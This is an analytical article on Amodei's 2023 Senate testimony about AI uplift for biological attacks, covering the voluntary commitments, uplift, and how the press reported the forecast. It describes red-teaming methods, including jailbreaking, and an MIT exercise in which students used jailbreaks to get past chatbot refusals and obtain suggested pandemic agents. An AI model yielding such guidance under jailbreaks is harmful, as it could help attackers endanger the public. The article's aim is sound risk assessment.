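# The July 2023 US Senate testimony on AI-enabled biological attacks and its effect on policy

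## What was the hearing, and why did biological weapons come up?

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic builds large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then answer questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT had brought such programs to the general public eight months earlier, and at the time no federal law set safety duties specifically for the companies developing them. Three months after the hearing President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included measures against the biological misuse of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

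### The subcommittee and its witnesses

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in 2023. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The subcommittee covers legal issues around technology and social media, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies, according to Blumenthal's announcement of the hearing, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Other committees mostly handle biodefence, so Amodei was warning senators who usually dealt with platforms and privacy.

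The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five senators as present: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn, though Ossoff does not speak in it. Amodei testified under oath alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had helped invent the methods behind current AI, and Russell had spent a decade working on how to keep control of systems more capable than people.

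Blumenthal said he wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". He already had proposals for licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing and auditing by outsiders, limits on uses connected with elections and nuclear weapons, and more openness about how models work. He also wanted a new agency to run all this. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he said he doubted whether the Senate would act at all, given its failure to act on social media.

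Biological weapons had come up in the Senate before the July hearing. Amodei's written statement cites Senate testimony of 8 March 2023 in which Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised similar concerns. The subject came up again on 16 May, when the subcommittee held its first AI hearing, with thirteen senators attending and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as the main witness. The transcript of that hearing, also titled the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Ossoff pressing Altman to say which systems a law should cover. Altman answered that the easiest line to draw would be a compute threshold, which would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, but that he preferred to define the line by what a model can do. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman tried to put off the answer,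 then offered two off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that "could help create novel biological agents".

Blumenthal had read the witnesses' statements before the July hearing, and he spoke of engineered pandemic viruses before any of them testified. Russell wanted the government to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules, and one of his examples of a violation was helping terrorists build biological weapons. Bengio worried that people without much expertise could misuse powerful models that companies release for anyone to download. Only Amodei had a study to describe, which involved six months of work with biosecurity specialists.

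The biological warning was still a small part of the hearing. In *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023), the law firm Gibson Dunn sorted the senators' concerns into misinformation, national security, privacy and intellectual property, and gave the warning one paragraph under national security. Much of the questioning was about faked election videos, Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan, the pay of data workers in Kenya and the treatment of women in country music playlists. No senator asked Amodei for more detail on his study's findings than he had outlined.

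### What seven companies had promised at the White House

On 21 July, four days before the hearing, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, the first of which covers biology. The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them do harm. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as how a system might "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". Other clauses address the same risk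 less directly. The companies would share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would also publish their safety evaluations, though for dangerous capabilities only as far as publication was responsible. That exception is for information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, such as details that would help an attacker.

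Where the promises concerned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models, so the promises did not cover Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that same month. They also set no result that a model had to reach, so a company could have found a serious biological risk and released the model anyway without breaking its promise.

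Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He complained that, on the most serious issues, several amounted to a promise to give attention to the problem. The biological clause says almost exactly that. The White House also described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covered substantially the same ground. The day before the hearing, Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a more basic problem in commentary published by CNAS (2023). He welcomed the promise of outside testing but noted that nobody had a straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities.

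Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and said that an executive order was being prepared. The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), softened the biological clause slightly. Companies would now attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which left them some room to decide that biology was not relevant. Apple signed in July 2024, and that day's White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), states that Executive Order 14110 had built on the commitments. The biological clause was public on 21 July, before the hearing, so it cannot have been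 a response to what Amodei said there, although Anthropic was one of the companies that agreed to it.

### What stands between intent and an attack

Someone who wants to attack with a biological weapon has to plan, obtain what the plan needs, produce something that works, and use it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

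Here each $p$ is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the attacker has got through the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three stages each have a 1 in 2 chance and the fourth has a 1 in 100 chance. The attacker then succeeds 1 time in 800. Perfect help from AI with the three easier stages raises that to 1 in 100, while help that makes the hard stage as easy as the others raises it to 1 in 16. The danger a model adds may therefore depend more on whether it helps with the hardest stage than on how well it answers most questions.

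For a long time the hardest point has had much to do with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to get from written sources. A trained laboratory worker notices when something looks wrong and knows what to try next, and written instructions rarely capture all of this. The usual illustration is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and scientifically trained members in the early 1990s and still failed in its attempts at biological attack. (How much of that failure came down to missing skill, and how much to bad organisation, is open to argument.)

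In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) based his argument on a barrier of this general kind. He wrote that certain steps need specialised expertise and knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. This description covers both scarce knowledge and manual skill, which a language model might affect quite differently. Scarce knowledge is found in obscure papers or in the heads of a few specialists who could write it down if asked, and a model trained on enough text might reproduce it, explain it to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. Manual skill takes practice, which a chatbot cannot do for the user. In July 2023 there was very little public evidence on whether good step-by-step advice could replace some of that practice.

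Other kinds of AI besides general chatbots also matter to biology. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that scientists use to engineer biological systems. In a statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum later in 2023, the biotechnology researcher Alexander Titus argued that the risks from the two kinds would take different forms and that regulators should treat them differently. Roughly, a chatbot might enable more people to attempt an attack, while a design tool might extend what skilled people can do. Amodei's warning was about chatbots and the models behind them.

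### Red teaming and uplift

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, describes how the company does red teaming for biology. Specialists first work out which information is dangerous, how separate pieces combine to create harm, and how accurate and how frequent a model's answers would have to be before they mattered. They and people who know language models then spend a hundred hours or more questioning the model, including by "jailbreaking" it, or getting round its trained refusals. Finally, they turn what they have learned into automated tests that the company can run again on later models.

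Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic, which used leading biosecurity experts to test its models, with a company he did not name that had basically given the same job to graduate students. He noted that no law required either company to do better. Amodei agreed that testers need a high level of expertise but cautioned against setting permanent requirements, because a test that looks reliable today may turn out not to be.

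Even very good red teaming shows only what a model can be made to write. What a person could do with the answers is measured by uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Anthropic distinguished two forms of uplift, reaching the same result faster and accomplishing things that would otherwise have been out of reach. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points. A model can answer an alarming question correctly and still provide no uplift if people could have found the same answer with the search engine.

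Measuring uplift properly requires a controlled experiment with a comparison group, which is slower and more expensive than asking experts to question a model. Both kinds of work were under way by the time of the hearing or soon after. Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, reported in December 2023 that his firm had been working with developers since February. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023) lists red teaming, evaluations for continued testing and controlled experiments as separate parts of that work.

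### Gene synthesis and its screening

Some defences against AI-enabled biological attacks can work outside the AI model. One is gene synthesis screening. Gene synthesis companies make and ship DNA and RNA based on sequences that customers send as text. Researchers in medicine and agriculture depend on this service, but an attacker might want to use it too. In screening, the company checks before filling an order whether the sequence matches something known to be dangerous and whether the customer is a real institution with a legitimate reason for the order.

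Screening is useful because it works at the point where information is turned into physical material, so it makes no difference whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. But it protects only as far as manufacturers take part, and in July 2023 federal policy left screening voluntary. The White House commitments of that month and Amodei's written testimony contain nothing on screening.

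### Which documents bind whom

Officials and legislators can respond to a warning like this in several ways, and the legal force of those responses varies a great deal.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee of Congress | Nobody; it produces testimony and a public record | It has no legal effect to undo |
| Voluntary commitment | A company | Nobody, apart from general law such as the ban on deceiving customers | The company abandons it |
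| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | Any later president can revoke it |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The people, companies and agencies it covers | Congress repeals it, it expires, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency regulation | An agency using power that a statute gives it | Those within reach of the statute | The agency repeals it, usually after public comment, or a court or Congress overturns it |
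| Agency guidance | An agency | Nobody outside government by itself; it recommends or explains | The agency withdraws or replaces it |

Executive orders and guidance can reach further than the table suggests. A president cannot normally create new duties for private companies by signing an order, but can use powers that Congress has already granted by statute. Executive Order 14110 did this when it called for reports from AI developers. Guidance can become binding when the government makes it a condition of funding. A laboratory that is otherwise free to ignore a recommendation on where to buy DNA may have to follow it as a term of a federal research grant. That duty lasts only as long as the government keeps the condition.

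Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a statute, which is harder to obtain and to undo than the other options. Amodei also asked for one. He wrote that legislation could go beyond the White House commitments by making safety tests mandatory for all models and requiring models to pass them before release.

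## What did Amodei claim, and on what evidence?

### The written forecast and the spoken one

Amodei gave the subcommittee his forecast in a six-page written statement and again in a few minutes of opening remarks. He wrote that extending current progress two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI systems would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" needed to cause biological harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he spoke almost the same sentence aloud but left out the condition about guardrails and mitigations.

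| Part of the claim | Written statement | Opening remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Role of scarce knowledge | Certain harmful steps require it | The same, and its scarcity is "one of the things that currently keeps us safe" |
| Current models | First signs of "risk" | First signs of "danger" |
| Condition | Safeguards are not put in place | None |
| Result | More people with the "technical capability" for a large-scale attack | More people able to "carry out" such attacks |

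With the condition, Amodei's forecast is about models that lack adequate safeguards, so it could be correct even if every company had installed good ones by 2025. His central sentence leaves the condition out and sounds like a prediction of what will happen whatever anyone does. He probably did not mean to change the claim, since he then described Anthropic's own safeguards and asked for legislation. But a listener who remembered only that sentence would have remembered the stronger version.

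Amodei did not predict in either version that an attack will happen, and he did not put a number on "substantial risk". Someone with the technical capability for an attack may not want to carry one out, or may fail to get the materials.

His later answers changed the claim a little more. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is a stronger claim than a substantial risk. Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for the one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei repeated his call for testing and said that on biological risks he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He added that if nothing restrained AI systems by then, "we're going to have a really bad time", restoring a condition he had dropped from his opening remarks. Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to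 July 2026, so by mentioning 2024 he allowed for an earlier date than he had given Blumenthal.

Taken together, Amodei's statements mean roughly that by 2025 or 2026, and possibly sooner, there would be a substantial risk of models without adequate safeguards giving many more people the knowledge needed for a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei divided AI risks into short, medium and long term, and placed this danger in the medium term. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present, while long-term risks came from systems that might act on their own and escape control. He wanted senators to concentrate on the medium term because he thought the long-term risks too abstract to legislate for directly. He also named cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology as medium-term concerns, but the study he described was about biology, and he wrote only that Anthropic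 suspected similar misuse might be possible in those other areas.

### The steps of the argument

Without the policy advice around it, the argument runs as follows.

1. Certain steps in producing a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot get from Google or a textbook.
2. The scarcity of that knowledge helps to prevent attacks.
3. Current models can supply some of it, with gaps and errors.
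4. Models are improving fast, and the causes of the improvement are unlikely to weaken soon.
5. In two to three years, models may therefore be able to supply all of it.
6. Many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack.

Anthropic's study is direct evidence about the claim on current models. The claim about two to three years ahead is an extrapolation, and supporting it requires a reason to expect that the gaps in a model's biological knowledge will close as fast as AI improves in general.

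The conclusion about attacks also assumes that a lack of knowledge is what stops most people who would otherwise succeed. A model that filled every gap in an attacker's knowledge would not be enough if the attacker failed at another stage, such as the laboratory work. Amodei allowed for this with the phrase "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are other protections. He did not say how much protection would remain if the knowledge became easy to get. So he could be wrong about how many people could carry out an attack even if he is right about the knowledge models can provide.

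### Why growth in computing does not settle the question

Amodei gave figures for only one part of his argument, the pace of progress. He wrote that one can roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

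A doubling every two years is a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, in one year. The slow and fast ends of his ranges therefore give these annual totals:

$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.7 \qquad\qquad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$$

Over two years the growth is between 32-fold and 400-fold, and over three years between about 180-fold and 8,000-fold. Even on his own figures, then, the models at the end of his forecast window might have had 32 times the effective computing behind them or 8,000 times. (Effective computing here means the amount of calculation, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it.)

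Growth on that scale is a good reason to expect better models. But to draw a conclusion about attackers, one also has to know how much a model's answers in biology improve with more computing, and how much a person's chance of success rises with better answers. Amodei's statement includes no figure for either.

An invented example shows how much the first of these matters. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of the questions right on a biology test, and gains 10 percentage points each time effective computing grows tenfold. Its score would rise to 55 per cent with 32-fold growth and 79 per cent with 8,000-fold growth. If it gained only 2 points each time, the same growth would take it to 43 and 48 per cent. Only experiments on actual models can show which case is closer to the truth.

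Getting from test scores to practical help is harder still, because, as Anthropic noted in its account of the study, causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information strung together. Imagine a project that needs ten correct answers in a row, with no opportunity to check any of them. The chance of getting all ten right is:

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.003 \qquad 0.79^{10} \approx 0.09 \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

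A model that is right 79 per cent of the time would complete the chain about one time in eleven, while at 95 per cent it would succeed more often than not. This calculation is crude, because real people can check some answers and ask again. It still weakens Amodei's inference, since a model can improve a lot and remain poor at the whole task. But it is no reason for complacency, because a model that fails at the whole task may need only a modest improvement to succeed.

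In a small controlled study, Anthropic later found that a newer model helped novices somewhat, but even the best plan by a participant with access to the model had critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

As an example of rapid progress, Amodei wrote that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, yet by 2023 chatbots often did. He also wrote that he had helped to document the smooth trend of improvement at OpenAI in 2018. If overall progress is smooth but particular abilities surprise experts, the trend is a weak guide to when any one ability will arrive, and AI help with biological attacks could have come earlier than he forecast or much later.

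### What Anthropic published about its study

The day after the hearing, Anthropic published a more detailed account than Amodei had given the senators. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours red teaming its model with biosecurity experts, or about six hours a week if the total was close to 150. It also developed quantitative tests of the model's capabilities.

The experts used a private, secure connection to the model, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic applied to its public products. That was a sensible way to test a forecast about models without safeguards, but the results do not show what a member of the public could have got from Claude 2.

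Anthropic reported that leading models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but frequent in others. Larger models seemed more capable, and the company expected that access to other software tools could increase models' capabilities further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could let someone misusing biology work faster than with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that serious risks might arrive in two to three years "rather than five or more".

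Neither Amodei's written statement nor his remarks at the hearing included Anthropic's judgement that the present effects were probably small. He told senators that current models filled in the steps "incompletely and unreliably", which suggests a small effect, but an unreliable model can still make a big difference to someone who knows which answers to trust. He also told them that every official briefed on the results had found them disquieting.

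Anthropic did not publish the number of experts, the areas they studied, the tasks they set or any scores. It also did not say how often "frequently" meant, or how much better the larger models had performed. The missing scores make Amodei's forecast especially hard for outsiders to check. He called it a "straightforward extrapolation", but checking it would require results from at least two models of different sizes or dates, and preferably more. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were highly sensitive, and Amodei offered senators private briefings.

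Anthropic's published account of the study does not report any measurement of how much models speed up progress towards harm compared with, for example, a search engine. In its plans for future research, the company called it "very important" to measure this repeatedly. The claim that models could help more than the internet alone therefore seems to have come mainly from the experts' judgement. People with decades of experience in biosecurity are well placed to recognise an answer that would be hard to find elsewhere, but less well placed to judge what a beginner could do with it.

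The study also found that fairly simple changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters that check a model's text made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert-level information an attacker would need. Anthropic had put both into its public model but did not publish figures on how well they worked. Amodei's written statement mentions training under "constitutional AI", a method that gives a model a set of explicit written principles to follow. At the hearing, in an answer about election misinformation, he cautioned that a model will not necessarily follow such principles.

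### What Amodei asked Congress to do

A willing company can do a lot to reduce the risk in its own products if safeguards are fairly easy to add. Amodei was more worried about AI outside such companies' control. He wrote that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model from a company's servers, or adapt an openly released model once open models became powerful enough.

Amodei's first proposal was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models that companies store. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, since a model could leave the country through theft or uncontrolled release. He wanted both to keep the technology from hostile users and to preserve a lead large enough for the United States to impose strict rules on its own companies. Hawley questioned him at length about this proposal, mainly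 about chips and a possible invasion of Taiwan. Amodei related the subject to his forecast, saying that moving chip production would take perhaps five to seven years, while he expected "some of these very scary applications" in two to three.

The second was a legal requirement to test and audit new, more powerful models. Tests would take place at regular points during training and before release, and outside testers and government security experts would run some of them. National security risks, including the misuse of biology, would have top priority, but the system could also cover bias, privacy and copyright. Amodei accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". When Blumenthal asked about safety brakes, Amodei agreed that there should be a way to recall or change a model that passed its tests but turned out to be unsafe.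 He had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones more powers, as long as Congress acted quickly.

Amodei's third proposal was public funding for measurement. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, oversee testing, and supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give a wider range of researchers the means to study AI. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp".

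Amodei called for mandatory tests before release, but he also wrote that the science of such testing was in its infancy. A law that requires a model to pass before release needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. He presented mandatory testing and his call for funding as supporting each other, which is reasonable over a decade, but over two to three years Congress would have had to write the requirement while researchers were still working out what a pass should mean.

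All three proposals concern AI systems and the hardware behind them. None would make biological materials harder to obtain, whether through gene synthesis screening or any other measure. This omission is a little odd, given that Amodei was warning about biological weapons. He was also worried about models that American law would not reach, and screening could still offer some protection against those. Fortune (2026) reported that he and other AI chief executives later signed a letter asking Congress for screening of synthetic materials that could go into bioweapons.

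### What Bengio and Russell added

Bengio came closest to a proposal on the biological side. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he recommended monitoring and restricting the sensitive data that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies share and the new or modified organisms they create. The recommendation came near the end of a long list. He did not explain how it would work, and no senator asked him about it.

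His account of the danger was broader than Amodei's. He wrote that people could already use existing AI systems to cause harm intentionally, and he expected better systems to make dangerous research accessible to many more people without expertise. He also warned that biological design tools could help to design weapons as well as medicines. At the hearing he argued that specialists in biological and chemical weapons, national security and AI should work together on countermeasures, in organisations that do not have to make a profit. He also wanted international safety rules, because both computer viruses and biological ones cross borders.

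Unlike Amodei, Russell gave the subcommittee public evidence (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He cited a study in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to propose toxic compounds, and an MIT exercise in which students questioned chatbots about biological threats for an hour. He called the result of the exercise disturbing. Bengio's statement appears to refer to the same exercise, so the two professors' warnings about chatbots were probably not independent.

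The drug-discovery system only proposed chemicals, which is far from making them. The MIT exercise showed what chatbots would tell people without the relevant skills. As Russell described it, it did not test whether those people could have found the same information by searching, or whether they could have used it. Amodei's study went deeper, with experts and many more hours, but the public could not examine it. Senators could therefore check the drug-discovery and MIT studies, but little of what was probably the better evidence.

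### What the senators asked about biology

Blumenthal brought up biology more than any other senator, and he made the forecast sound more urgent than the written testimony did. He said in his opening statement that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and possibly less. Amodei had written that they could be two to three years away. Bengio had not put a date on biological misuse, though he had written that human-level AI might be only a few years away.

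Later, Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within reach against "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, choose who should be president or decide to poison a city's water. Amodei replied that the biological risks he had testified about were likely in two to three years, while risks from truly autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. The distinction matters for policy because a person who misuses a chatbot still has to prepare and carry out the attack, and can be stopped at any stage.

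In a question about the biological study, Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei was cautious about permanent requirements, partly because of the study itself. He said the key in biology had been to bring in world experts and concentrate on a few things, but other fields might need something else. He compared regulators to people inspecting aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, who would need rules that could change as they learned why planes crash.

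Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report dangerous failures, and all three witnesses agreed that they should. Amodei said that Anthropic's work on biological harms had led it to try out a process for telling other AI companies about the risks it found, though he distinguished this from reporting to the public.

The longest exchange relevant to biology was about openly released models. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had written to Meta about its LLaMA model, and he asked for the witnesses' views. Bengio warned about misuse by people without much expertise, but Amodei thought the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, and that open release was good for science in most fields. He was concerned about what would happen if companies kept releasing larger models this way as biological risks emerged. A company that keeps control of its model can monitor how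 people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will answer, but it loses these options once anyone can download the model.

Nobody asked Amodei how he had derived a date from his growth figures, or what would have shown the forecast to be wrong. Nobody asked about DNA suppliers either.

### How the press reported the claim

News reports differed in which qualifications they kept. The Washington Post's headline, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), was accurate enough. The opening paragraphs of the full story, which the Press Herald reprinted, reported that Amodei feared AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years". His full range of two to three years appeared only much further down. The story also described attackers "bypassing tight industry controls", whereas Amodei had spoken of scarce knowledge.

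Bartz's Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, changed the claim more. It quoted Amodei as saying that current tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation before "incompletely and unreliably". It left out the two-to-three-year forecast and attached the words about "many more actors" to his statement about a grave threat, though in the transcript they belong to the forecast. Bartz did make clear that Amodei considered this a medium-term risk and that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon, but a careful reader would have had very little idea of when he expected the danger to arrive.

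Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the claim that AI is much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence and to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. The claim about human intelligence is closer to Bengio's testimony than to Amodei's. The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, which stated a risk as a certainty, but it later included both the unreliability of current models and the forecast's time frame. It also repeated Blumenthal's remark about two years. Kasperowicz's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Fox News, 2023) gave the most complete account, quoting the spoken forecast almost in full and covering all three proposals.

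None of these reports included the condition about guardrails as Amodei had written it. The omission is partly excusable because he did not state the condition in his opening remarks. The Post came closest by quoting his later comment that things would go badly without restraints on AI systems.

The Post also raised the question of motive. It noted that sceptics thought exaggerated claims about AI's power could help companies sell it, and that Anthropic had taken about $300 million from Google while presenting itself as a more careful alternative to Big Tech. The sceptics' complaint was about AI in general, and the story did not quote anyone who disputed the biological finding itself. Amodei's proposals could have required Anthropic to spend time and money, which is some evidence that he was sincere. They might also have favoured Anthropic, which already had a testing programme, over rivals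 that had none or that released their models openly. His interests cannot show whether the forecast was sound, but they were a good reason for people outside the company to check the study's results.

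## What was withheld, and who received the details?

Amodei wrote in his statement that he would describe Anthropic's findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". Neither his statement nor Anthropic's account of the following day gave the experts' names, the tasks they had set, the model's scores or any comparison with people working without the model.

Instead, he offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He wrote that the company had recently briefed US government officials and people at private research institutes, and that all of them had found the results disquieting. (At the hearing he mentioned only the officials.) He did not say how many people the company had briefed, where they worked or what they knew about biology.

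How far such a report should move a listener depends on how the same people would have reacted to a smaller threat. Suppose a senator starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that officials would call a briefing disquieting 95 per cent of the time if the danger were serious, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. The senator's new odds are:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 0.51$$

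Odds of 0.51 correspond to a probability of about 34 per cent, so the senator has learned very little. If a minor danger had only a 20 per cent chance of disturbing officials, the probability would rise to about 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but 80 per cent seems more realistic than 20 for that chance, since a briefing on what a chatbot will explain about biological weapons would disturb almost anyone. The opinions of several officials who saw the same presentation are also not independent.

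### Who heard more in private

One private briefing later became public. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific tested models for Anthropic, briefed White House officials in spring 2023, a few months before the hearing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a small black box containing a dozen test tubes. They held ingredients that might cause a pandemic if combined correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

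The officials in that room received far more vivid evidence than the senators did, though it was not necessarily better. Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, so the box showed what an expert could collect with a chatbot's help, and an expert might have managed the same with a good library. Combining the ingredients correctly is also the step that depends most on tacit knowledge. Unlike readers of Amodei's testimony, the officials could question Casagrande about these points.

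Anthropic also passed information to its competitors. Amodei called this a "responsible disclosure process", a term from computer security. There, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then usually publishes. Amodei did not mention a publication stage for Anthropic's process. He suggested that companies could share remedies as well as information about risks, and he expected many of the remedies to be easy to apply. So telling companies first makes sense, because they can retrain a model or add a filter. But they were also the businesses Congress was considering regulating, and they might end up knowing more about the danger than the people writing the rules.

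At least one senator had talked to Amodei about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. Blumenthal recalls the conversation in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. It seems to have partly prompted his question about testers' qualifications, because he thought Amodei had told him about the company that relied on graduate students. He did not say when they had spoken, or whether Amodei had described results as well as methods.

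It is unclear whether anyone else took up the offer. Blumenthal kept the hearing record open for two weeks for written questions and said he might send some himself, but the published volume lists none. Apart from the transcript and the witnesses' statements, it lists only a newspaper article about data workers in Kenya, which Hawley submitted. The volume does not show any senator requesting or receiving a briefing, but this is weak evidence that none took place, since a meeting in a senator's office would not normally appear in a hearing record. The public therefore cannot tell which senators, if any, knew more than Amodei had said aloud when they drafted bills.

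### The MIT classroom exercise

Other people warning about the same danger published much more. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., June 2023) described the MIT exercise that Russell cited at the hearing. Students without a scientific background, along with instructors, worked in three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, which allowed 25 questions. It had to get the chatbots to guide it through planning a pandemic.

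Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four possible agents and outlined how someone might obtain them. Two groups used well-known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals. The paper concludes that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

This conclusion is much stronger than the exercise can support. Besides having no comparison group, Soice and colleagues let the students use search engines on their own devices, so they could not separate the chatbots' contribution from that of ordinary searching. They acknowledged some limits, describing a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records or repeated prompts. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, though they attributed this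 mainly to how little is publicly known about which agents would cause one.

They also explained why they published. One of the four agents would certainly cause a pandemic if someone released it, but they considered it out of reach for people without scientific training. The others were unlikely to cause one even if released deliberately. They therefore judged that revealing the vulnerability was a tolerable risk and that the warning might lead to better defences. This reasoning applies less well to the paper's discussion of weaknesses in how DNA suppliers check orders, because those weaknesses would matter whatever the agent.

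Because they had described what the students did, readers could see why they recommended particular remedies. They wanted outside experts to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. They wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they thought would mean losing less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. And they wanted universal screening of synthetic DNA. (Kevin Esvelt, the senior researcher on the paper, was also affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening, so he had an interest of his own in that recommendation.)

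### What Casagrande told the Senate's AI forum

Casagrande gave his own public account in December 2023, in a written statement to Senator Schumer's AI forum. He called it a high-level summary of what he could share, but it included a good deal of what Anthropic had withheld in July. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) had already identified the experts in November, when it reported that Anthropic hired Gryphon for the 150 hours of testing.

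Casagrande's team wrote several dozen questions about the critical gaps in knowledge that an attacker would have to fill, from the start of a project to the end. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

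"At least sometimes" is a low bar when a question is repeated. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten is:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

An expert can pick out the one right answer in ten, but a beginner who cannot may be no better off than before, and perhaps worse off. The result for most questions is therefore better evidence of what the models contained than of what a novice could get from them. The critical questions that models answered correctly nearly every time are more worrying, but Casagrande did not say how many there were.

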